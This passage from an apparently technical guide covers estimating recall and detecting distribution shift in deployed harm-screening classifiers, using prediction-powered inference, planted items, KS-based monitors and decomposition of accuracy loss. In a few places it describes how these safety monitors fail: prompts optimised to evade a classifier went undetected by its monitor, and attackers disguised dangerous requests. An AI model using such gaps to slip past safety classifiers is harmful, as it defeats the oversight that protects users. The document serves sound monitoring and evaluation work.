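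A different error occurs when the labelling model tends to miss the same harmful outputs as the first classifier. The recall in the formula must be the labelling model's recall on outputs that the first classifier missed, which may be much harder than the examples used to validate the labelling model. If the labelling model detects only 30% of them and the developer assumes 90%, the formula gives 67 misses instead of 200, and estimated recall rises to 92%. If the labelling model flags nothing, the measured rate is zero and, as Zhang, Wang and Lei point out, no correction can recover the true rate, so people have to label some of the conversations.

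Another approach is to have people check every output that the labelling model calls harmful. In the original example, they would read 1,169 outputs and confirm 180 misses, which proves that recall is at most 800 / 980, or 82%. They can't establish a lower limit this way because they don't see the harmful outputs that both models missed. If the labelling model recognised only 20 of the 200 misses, the upper limit would be 98%, which would still be correct but not very useful.

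### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a way to combine many model labels with a few human ones without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. For a rate of harm, the steps are:

1. The model labels N outputs, and the developer computes the share it calls harmful.
2. People label a random sample of n outputs from the same traffic, and the model labels those too.
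3. The developer adds the average difference between the human and model labels to the share from step 1.

If f(x) is the model's label and y the human one, the estimate is

rate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

The average of the model's judgements f over the N unlabelled items may be badly biased, but the average of y − f over the n items with human judgements y estimates that bias, and adding it to the first average cancels the bias. The standard error is √(Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n). Because N is large, the standard error depends mainly on how often people and the model disagree.

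The method works well for estimating precision. Suppose people label 500 of the 10,790 flagged outputs, and a labelling model correctly labels 90% of the harmful ones and mislabels 2% of the acceptable ones as harmful. Adding the model's labels reduces the standard error of the precision estimate from 1.2 percentage points to 0.8. Achieving the same error without the model would take about 1,170 human labels.

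It works much less well for missed harm. Disagreements have to be rarer than the misses themselves, or the model's labels add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the model. It multiplies the model's labels by a factor η in both averages. Setting η to 0 uses only human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value is

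η = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)]

The standard errors below are for the number of misses, given 2,000 human labels and a labelling model that detects 90% of the misses.

| Labelling model's false-positive rate | Human labels alone | Original method | Best η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 310 | 710 | 290 |
| 0.01% | 310 | 240 | 200 |

Even the last column is optimistic, because the developer has to estimate η from the data. Two thirds of such samples contain no harmful output. In those samples the estimated covariance is zero, so η is zero and the model's labels don't help. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating how many human labels a study will need. It warns that planners who treat model labels as human labels will collect too few human labels.

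Prediction-powered inference remains unbiased even when the classifier and the labelling model miss the same harmful outputs, because the human labels come from a random sample that sometimes includes those outputs. But a single estimate can still be far off. If both models miss the same 180 harmful outputs, 2,000 random human labels will include none of them about 70% of the time. The estimate then leaves out all 180, and the standard error doesn't reflect the omission because the developer calculates it from the same sample.

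### Planted test items

A developer can estimate recall by adding known harmful outputs to the traffic and counting how many the classifier flags. If it flags 320 of 400, estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 76% to 84%. A random audit would need hundreds of thousands of labels to be as precise, because harmful outputs are rare.

But recall on the planted items equals recall on real harmful outputs only if the two are equally hard to recognise. *CorrectGuard* makes the same objection to audits that use test items written by researchers. Suppose the planted items represent only 60% of real harmful outputs, and the classifier catches 30% of the rest. True recall is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, or 60%. Planting more items of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

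Developers often make this problem worse by collecting harmful examples from earlier flags, because the planted items then leave out any type of harm that earlier classifiers missed. If a language model writes or selects the items, they will also leave out the types of harm it overlooks.

Planted items are more reliable for finding out whether the system works at all. In the food-ordering study, the language model that judged the conversations often detected the defects. It wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs in 220 conversations, but the pass/fail check did not use them. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A single planted defect could have shown that defects were passing the check. Likewise, planting harmful outputs on every route to users can reveal a route where someone has switched the classifier off.

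### Why unlabelled data are not enough

All the methods so far need either some labels from deployed traffic or test items that stand in for it. Comparing unlabelled traffic with the labelled development set is not enough on its own to determine deployed accuracy, because the same unlabelled traffic can be consistent with very different levels of accuracy.

Suppose the developer knows the development-set results and sees that the classifier now flags 1.079% of outputs. This has at least two possible explanations. Harmful outputs may have become rarer without changing in appearance, so that recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged. Or the mix of outputs may have changed while the share that are harmful stayed at 98.8% (80 of 81) among flagged outputs and 16.8% (20 of 119) among unflagged ones.

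| What stayed the same | Prevalence | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and false-positive rate | 0.1% | 80% | 99.0% |
| Share of harmful outputs among flagged and unflagged texts | 17.7% | 6% | 83.4% |

Both explanations fit the development results and the number of flags exactly. The developer would probably reject the second because 17.7% is an implausible prevalence for chatbot outputs, but that judgement relies on outside knowledge.

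No automatic method can reliably estimate accuracy from unlabelled texts under every possible shift between development and deployment. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who knows the full distributions of development texts and labels, P(x, y), and of deployed texts, P(x). It proves that this person can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the deployed texts only if assumptions about the shift determine P(y|x), the probability that each deployed text is harmful. Anyone who knew these probabilities could build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

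Methods that estimate accuracy without labels therefore work only when their assumptions hold. Garg and colleagues propose Average Thresholded Confidence, which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of development examples below it equals the development error rate. The share of deployed examples below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate after deployment. In the running example, the classifier made 21 errors on 200 examples, so the threshold would be set with 21 of the 200 examples below it. If 15% of deployed outputs fell below that threshold, the estimated accuracy would be 85%.

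The method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on image and language benchmarks. It can fail when a classifier starts to make wrong predictions with high confidence, as in the simulated chatbot updates described earlier. It also estimates accuracy, which is a poor measure of missed harm when harm is rare.

Microsoft developed CorrectGuard to predict when guard models err in services where privacy rules prevent people from reading users' requests. On average across 13 held-out datasets, the weakest of three guard models gave the right verdict 58% of the time, while the best predictor correctly judged whether the verdict was right 84% of the time. For the strongest guard model, the figures were 69% and 83%.

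These predictions can help a developer decide which verdicts to trust. Using the best rankings, a developer could accept between 24% and 36% of verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%. But because of the poor calibration described earlier, *CorrectGuard* recommends the method for ranking verdicts rather than for measuring accuracy. If people are allowed to read some of the traffic, a developer could use the ranking to choose which outputs to sample more heavily for review.

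### Monitors that watch for change

Some monitors try only to detect that traffic has changed, without estimating accuracy. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one that compares the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

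D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold set using streams with no change.

Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five types of shift. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 inputs. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 tests, but in the remaining tests it raised one before the shift began, on the matching stream, or both.

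The test measures changes in scores, not loss of accuracy. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 mostly harmful ones. A classifier that recognised the harmful prompts perfectly would set off the alarm because its scores would jump, while one that missed them might not set it off. In a separate test, Leong used 22 prompts optimised to fool one of the classifiers, and that classifier's own monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. The runs reused the same few prompts, so the exact rate is unreliable, but one would expect the monitor to fail when harmful prompts get the same low scores as harmless ones.

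Leong's shifts were also far larger than most changes in harmful traffic. In a simulation that mixed new prompts into ordinary traffic, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected the change at least 80% of the time only once the new prompts reached 20% of the stream. Two methods that accumulate small deviations over time could detect a 4% share, but only after more than 900 inputs.

When only 0.1% of traffic is harmful, even a complete change in the harmful outputs can change D by at most 0.001. With a large reference set and a window of w independent scores, D exceeds about 1.36/√w by chance 5% of the time. Lowering that threshold to 0.001 would require a window of about 1.8 million scores. With a window that large, equally small changes in harmless traffic could also set off the alarm.

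Even harmless variation causes false alarms with small windows. When Leong mixed ordinary requests from several sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

A monitor with some labels can detect changes that leave the texts looking the same, but it may be slow. Priye and colleagues tested one that labelled 5% of the traffic in their request-sorting task. When they turned 2.5% of confident correct answers into errors, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. The task wasn't harm screening, but missed harm would usually be much rarer than these errors, so it may be even harder to detect.

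*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses prediction-powered inference to track a model's average error over time (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper limit on the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The limits remain valid however often the developer checks them. The guarantee against false alarms requires no assumptions about the labelling model, but the monitor needs some true labels from every period.

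In their experiments, each time step supplied one labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones. The table shows when the true average error passed the permitted level and when each monitor raised an alarm.

| Task | Error passed the limit | Prediction-powered monitor | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Question answering with harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

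On the image task, a monitor without labels never raised an alarm during the test. Model-generated labels shortened the delay by 30 to 40 steps but didn't remove it. Stronger labelling models helped more. On the question-answering task, the average alarm came at about step 509 with the weakest labelling model and step 450 with the strongest.

A developer who used this monitor for harm screening would need to choose the right error to track. If recall halved from 80% to 40% in the running example, the overall error rate would rise only from 1.02% to 1.06%, while the rate of missed harm would triple from 0.02% to 0.06% of outputs. But if reviewers labelled one random output per time step, they would see a missed harmful output only about once every 5,000 steps before the drop in recall and once every 1,700 steps after it.

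## How to tell overfitting from distribution shift

When recall drops after deployment, the developer needs to know whether tuning inflated the development score or the traffic changed, because the remedies differ. The developer can tell by also scoring the classifier on fresh examples from the original source, since the development and deployed scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two causes.

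### Three sets and one frozen classifier

The developer freezes the classifier, including its prompt and threshold, and scores it on three labelled sets:

1. the development set
2. a fresh sample from the same source, which played no part in any choice
3. a sample of deployed traffic

The drop from the first set to the second measures the effect of reuse and any contamination, and the drop from the second to the third measures the distribution gap. Both drops also include sampling error.

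The safest way to get a fresh sample is to collect extra examples at the start, split them at random and keep one part unused. Recht and colleagues knew of no such held-out part for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so they had to build new test sets, and they found the original distributions very hard to reproduce. If a new test set is harder than the original, the developer will mistake the resulting drop in accuracy for overfitting caused by reusing the original.

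*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* used this design on text, with more than 100 models. Scores on the fresh Wikipedia questions differed from scores on the old ones by 1.5 points on average. Scores fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Because the researchers had written all four sets of questions by the same procedure, they could attribute the larger drops to the texts.

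Harm-screening data rarely have that advantage. Crowdworkers may have labelled the development set, while the company's own reviewers label the deployed sample. One team should therefore relabel a random portion of all three sets, shuffled together, without seeing each item's source or original label. The portion has to include items originally labelled acceptable, since the team may judge some of them harmful.

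Suppose the classifier catches 324 of 400 deployed outputs that reviewers called harmful, a recall of 81%. If the common team judges 40 of the 76 missed outputs acceptable and changes no other labels, recall rises to 324 / 360, or 90%, which means the apparent loss came from stricter labelling.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made a similar check on images in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Trained annotators relabelled 40,000 images from the original ImageNet and its rebuilt version, and the researchers then tested how accurately five trained people classified images from both. The people did equally well on the two sets, while every model did worse on the rebuilt one. If faulty labels had caused the models' drop, the people's scores should have dropped too.

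### A worked example on recall

Suppose the labels agree and the three sets give these results.

| Set | Harmful items | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| Fresh, same source | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Deployed | 400 | 324 | 81% |

The 95% margin for a difference between two independent sets is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

- Reuse: 92 − 90 = 2 points, ± 5.6
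- Shift: 90 − 81 = 9 points, ± 5.7

The data show a shift, because the interval for its effect, about 3 to 15 points, excludes zero. The interval for reuse runs from about −4 to 8 points, so reuse may have had no effect, or it may have lowered accuracy by nearly as much as the shift did.

These margins assume independent items. If the harmful outputs are variants of a few jailbreaks and the design effect is 3, as in the earlier example, the margin for shift grows to 9.8 points, which makes even the shift uncertain.

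Small effects of reuse take many labels to detect. For a test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of d, each set needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Reliably detecting a fall from 92% to 89% takes about 1,500 harmful items per set. With 200 per set, the chance of detecting it is about 17%. Collecting more fresh examples has limited benefit because the development set has its own sampling error. If the development set has 200 harmful items, even an unlimited fresh sample raises that chance to only about 35%.

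The developer may not need to know whether tuning or luck raised the development score. Either way, the fresh sample's recall of 90% (95% interval about 85% to 93%) is a fair estimate for the original source. The developer also needs to make the same three-way comparison for the false-positive rate, using acceptable items, because that rate can change when recall doesn't.

### Comparing with an untuned baseline

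Sometimes there is no fresh sample, because the developer used every example or can no longer draw on the source. One substitute is a baseline that nobody tuned on the development set, such as a ready-made guard model at its default threshold. The baseline's loss should reflect only the shift. If both classifiers are equally sensitive to the shift, then

loss to reuse ≈ tuned classifier's drop − baseline's drop

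Suppose the tuned classifier's accuracy falls from 92% to 81% and the baseline's falls from 85% to 77%. The drops are 11 and 8 points, so the estimated effect of reusing the development set is 3 points. The margin of error on that estimate is about 8 points if the two classifiers' errors are unrelated, and smaller if they tend to miss the same items.

The assumption that distribution shift lowers both classifiers' accuracy equally is a strong one. In Recht and colleagues' model of skill and difficulty, harder examples lower a weaker classifier's accuracy more. A shift that lowers the baseline from 85% to 77% would lower a classifier at 92% to about 87%, so development-set reuse would account for 6 points instead of 3. Using a baseline with a similar development score reduces this problem.

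Human accuracy is a particularly misleading baseline. In the question-answering study, people lost little accuracy on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews because they were less sensitive than the models to the change of source. Subtracting their losses from the models' would attribute 11 points of the models' drop on Reddit and 14 on Amazon to reuse, even though fresh Wikipedia questions had shown almost no effect of reuse.

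The baseline must also be uncontaminated. A public guard model may have trained on the same public examples that the developer used for tuning. Its score would then drop on new data partly because it had already seen the old examples, and the comparison would understate how much of the developer's own drop came from overfitting.

### Plotting every configuration

A developer who recorded every configuration of prompt, threshold and model can score them all on the deployed sample and plot the new scores against the old. Overfitting makes the top scorers fall most, because luck on the development set helped put them at the top, whereas a shift tends to lower every configuration's score. With enough tuning, overfitting also bends the plot, because development scores keep rising while true performance levels off. The question-answering study tested for this bend on fresh Wikipedia questions and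 found a nearly straight line with a slope of 0.92.

Suppose a shift lowers every configuration by the same amount. The expected slope is then

slope = V / (V + N)

V is the variance of true recall across configurations, and N is the variance of the part of the sampling error that they don't share. With 200 harmful items, recall near 90% and errors correlated at 0.8, the unshared error has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. If true recall has a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, the slope is 0.82. If that standard deviation is only 1 point, the slope is 0.53, and nearly half of the variance in development scores is noise.

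The plot can miss overfitting in two ways. It doesn't show accuracy lost by reusing the development set if every configuration loses the same amount. It can also hide overfitting when a distribution shift hurts weak classifiers most, because the shift raises the slope while overfitting lowers it. For example, a slope of 1.2 from the shift and 0.82 from overfitting would multiply to about 1.

Distribution shift can also hurt the best classifiers most. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes entries to a competition with a task of labeling language models' reasoning as safe or unsafe. The validation examples came from the same source as the training data.

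| Approach | Validation F1 | Test F1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on 28 features | 0.502 | 0.362 | 14 |
| Rule that looks for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 | 27 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 | 29 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model | 0.834 | 0.448 | 39 |

The slope through these four points is about 0.4, which could reflect severe overfitting or distribution shift. The training examples averaged 40 to 56 steps of reasoning in one language, while the test examples averaged five steps and covered more than 15 languages. Condrey attributes the drops to this shift and argues that validation on the original source favours cues that work only there. Without a fresh sample from that source, we can't rule out that reusing the validation set caused some of the loss, but the change in length and language more likely caused most of a 39-point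 drop.

Condrey also calls the relation between validation and test scores inverse, but it is positive in the table, where the two approaches with the highest validation scores also have the highest test scores. The validation scores were far too high, but they were still somewhat useful for choosing an approach.

### Finding out whether the texts changed

Once the developer has established a shift, a two-sample classifier can show whether the texts themselves differ. The developer trains a classifier to distinguish development texts from deployment texts, then measures its AUC on texts it hasn't seen. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two sets apart.

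The test needs a control, in which the developer splits the development texts into two random halves and runs the same procedure on them. An AUC well above 0.5 would suggest that the test is faulty. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) included this control in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* when they compared three public benchmarks with the prompts they had used to train chatbots to refuse. The last three columns give the share of benchmark prompts that each chatbot answered harmfully after standard training.

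| Compared with the training prompts | AUC | Llama | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other training prompts (control) | 0.503 | – | – | – |
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 15.6% | 45.9% | 2.1% |
| SorryBench | 0.978 | 28.9% | 35.2% | 17.8% |
| HEx-PHI | 0.964 | 22.1% | 33.3% | 10.9% |

All three benchmarks differ clearly from the training prompts. But AdvBench, the easiest to tell apart from them, drew the fewest harmful answers from two of the three chatbots. So how easily a classifier can separate two sets of texts is a poor guide to how much harm the difference does.

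A detectable difference between development and deployment data may not affect the harm-screening classifier's performance. If a company starts putting its product's name in every answer, a two-sample classifier can reach an AUC of 1 from the name alone, but the harm-screening classifier may label every answer as it would have without the name.

Sorting texts by topic can be more informative. Kumar and colleagues found that harm categories with little training data made up 14% of the training prompts and 39% of the benchmark prompts. The chatbots with standard training answered harmfully 29.7% of the time in these categories and 16.5% of the time in the others. If the benchmarks had had the training data's mix of categories, the overall rate of 22% would have been only about 3 points lower.

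Some monitors are designed to respond only to changes that hurt accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for models that classify rows of tables. The monitor briefly retrains the model's final part to contradict the model's original predictions on a new batch while still labelling a set of known examples correctly. These goals conflict on familiar data, so errors on the known examples stay high. The conflict is weaker on data where the model is unsure of its predictions, so those errors fall and trigger the alarm.

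Across 14 datasets, this monitor did at least as well as existing methods on harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The proof that it detects shifts applies only to extreme shifts, and the condition the proof requires failed on all ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. They didn't test guard models.

### Estimating a change in prevalence

If accuracy or precision has changed but recall and the false-positive rate have not, the likely cause is a change in prevalence. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's own predictions, without labels from the new data. For two classes, the method is the Rogan–Gladen formula given earlier, applied to the share of traffic the classifier flags, with recall r and false-positive rate f measured on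 the original source.

The method can work with an inaccurate or uncalibrated classifier, but the original data must contain both harmful and acceptable texts, r and f must differ, and each kind of text must look the same as before. The share flagged then changes only if prevalence changes. In harm screening, the third condition is the doubtful one.

Lipton and colleagues also bound the estimate's error. The bound grows as the classifier gets worse at telling the classes apart, and it shrinks with more labelled original examples and more unlabelled new ones. When harm is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from f.

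Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 acceptable outputs, and the share of traffic it flags rises from 1.09% to 1.98%. The formula gives a rise in prevalence from 0.1% to 1.1%. But the exact interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the new prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.7%.

The formula could also be wrong. The classifier would flag the same share if prevalence stayed at 0.1% and the false-positive rate rose to 1.9%. Labelling 100 randomly chosen flags would distinguish the two explanations, because about 50 would be harmful under the first and about five under the second.

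A change in prevalence can't explain a fall in recall from 90% to 81%. The harmful outputs themselves, or their labels, must have changed.

### Separating changed inputs from changed labels

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a loss of accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed labels for the same inputs. The difficulty is that one can compare labels only on inputs that occur in both populations. They therefore define a common population C, in which a text has high weight only if it is frequent in both the original population D and the deployed population D′:

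c(x) ∝ d(x) · d′(x) / (d(x) + d′(x))

The lower-case letters stand for how frequent a text is in each population. With R(x) for the classifier's error rate on text x in the original population and R′(x) for its error rate in the deployed one, the increase in error is

E_D′[R′] − E_D[R] = (E_C[R] − E_D[R]) + (E_C[R′] − E_C[R]) + (E_D′[R′] − E_C[R′])

The first bracket is the effect of getting more of the familiar texts that the classifier finds hard. The second is the effect of changed labels on texts common to both populations. The third comes from texts that were rare or absent in the original data. To estimate them, the developer takes labelled samples from both populations and proceeds as follows:

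1. Train a two-sample classifier that gives each text the probability g(x) that it came from deployed traffic. The samples should be of equal size, or the developer has to correct for the difference.
2. Weight each original example by g(x) and each deployed example by 1 − g(x), so that texts typical of only one source count for little.
3. Compute the weighted error rate on each sample, as well as the two ordinary error rates.
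4. Subtract each of the four figures from the next.

The same arithmetic works for recall if x stands for a kind of text instead of an exact text. Suppose the harmful outputs behind the fall from 90% to 81% come in three kinds.

| Kind of output | Share of fresh sample | Share of deployed sample | Share of common population | Recall, fresh | Recall, deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 40% | 67% | 93% | 90% |
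| Stories | 20% | 40% | 33% | 78% | 75% |
| Computer code | 0% | 20% | 0% | – | 75% |

Reweighting the fresh sample to the common mix lowers recall from 90% to 88%. With the same mix, recall on deployed outputs is 85%. Adding the code and restoring the deployed mix lowers it to 81%. The 9-point drop therefore includes 2 points from the larger share of stories, 3 from lower recall within familiar kinds of output, and 4 from the remaining differences, here mainly code.

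The 3-point loss may have occurred because reviewers started to count borderline answers as harmful, or because the stories changed in ways that the category "stories" doesn't record. If the loss disappears with the common team's labels, the first explanation is right.

Cai and colleagues measured the original accuracy on held-out data from the same source to keep overfitting out of the calculation. A developer should likewise measure it on the fresh sample, because using the development set would mix the accuracy lost from reusing that set into the losses attributed to each part of the shift.

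They tried the method on census data, predicting whether a person has a job. They had created the shifts themselves, so they knew what the method should find.

| Training data | What the method identified | Remedy | Accuracy on the new population |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education levels, for use in Maryland | Changed labels for the same inputs | Add education levels | 61% → 70% |
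| Only people aged 25 or under | Inputs missing from the training data | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | Changed inputs, partly of kinds already in the data | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

A problem similar to the Maryland case arises in harm screening. An output can be harmless after one request and dangerous after another, as with the reagents that attackers renamed "food flavorings". If a classifier reads only outputs and the mix of requests changes, the correct label for a given output appears to change. Giving the classifier the request as well can fix this, just as adding education levels did for the employment model.

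The method fails when the two populations hardly overlap. If the two-sample classifier separates them perfectly, no text is common to both, and the weights are uninformative. Leong had a related problem when reweighting old examples to resemble new traffic. For three of four harm classifiers, a model separated the old and new embeddings perfectly, so every weight fell to the minimum allowed. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped in tests on one type of shift. The benchmarks in Kumar and colleagues' comparison, with AUCs of 0.964 and above, might cause the same problem.

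### Are shortcuts overfitting?

A classifier that relies on the style of its training source can pass the fresh-sample test and still fail in use. Fomin's probe likewise did much better on new examples from the datasets it was trained on than on datasets left out of training. Whether this counts as overfitting depends partly on how the term is defined.

Some researchers use "overfitting" broadly enough that a classifier can overfit to a whole data source, including the way it was labelled. *Are we done with ImageNet?* examines whether the field has begun to overfit to the quirks of ImageNet's labelling procedure. The researchers relabelled the validation images more carefully and found that recent classifiers had improved much less on the new labels than on the old ones.

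Under Recht and colleagues' identity, the same loss counts as distribution shift. If a cue works throughout the original population D, a classifier that uses it scores no higher on the development set S than on D, so the adaptivity gap is zero. The loss appears only on D′, where the cue no longer works.

Condrey gives an extreme example from another task in the competition, which was to distinguish human-written solutions from AI-written ones. One feature recorded whether a solution contained a "Final Answer" heading. The heading appeared in 93.6% of the training examples, which were all mathematics, and in none of the test examples, which were mostly from other fields. The feature would still have been useful on a fresh sample of mathematics solutions.

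The identity better indicates which test will expose the problem, because only data from another source can reveal a shortcut that works throughout the original one. Unlike the identity, the word "overfitting" conveys that tuning may have caused the loss of accuracy, as when an optimiser fills a prompt with narrow instructions.

### What to do about each cause

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The intervals are too wide to tell | Label more harmful items, from more independent groups |
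| Recall falls between the development set and the fresh sample | Report the fresh score, replace or enlarge the development set, and limit how often it gives feedback |
| The common team's labels remove the loss | Settle the policy, relabel the old examples, and choose the prompt and threshold again |
| Only prevalence has changed | Recalculate precision, recalibrate the scores, and reconsider the threshold |
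| Familiar but difficult texts are more common | Reweight the existing examples to match deployed traffic |
| New kinds of text have appeared | Collect and label examples of them |
| The same text now needs a different label | Label new examples, or give the classifier missing context such as the request |
| The classifier fails on every new source | Train on more varied sources, and choose between versions on sources left out of training |

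The chosen prompt may still be the best one available even if its accuracy falls on the fresh sample, because its earlier score may have been inflated. Blum and Hardt describe how Kaggle tries to prevent overfitting, mainly by limiting how often entrants can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports their scores. A developer can apply both limits to an automatic prompt optimiser. If the developer uses the fresh sample to choose a replacement prompt, that sample becomes part of the development data, and the next check needs a new one.

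Fixing one part of a shift can make another part worse. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains an image classifier to use features that look the same in old and new data. On satellite images, the method reduced the loss of accuracy caused by changed inputs. But it also made the relation between the features and the correct labels differ more between the old and new images, and overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary training. After any remedy, the developer has to remeasure recall and the false-positive rate on deployed traffic, because a smaller score on a two-sample test does not show that the classifier makes fewer mistakes.
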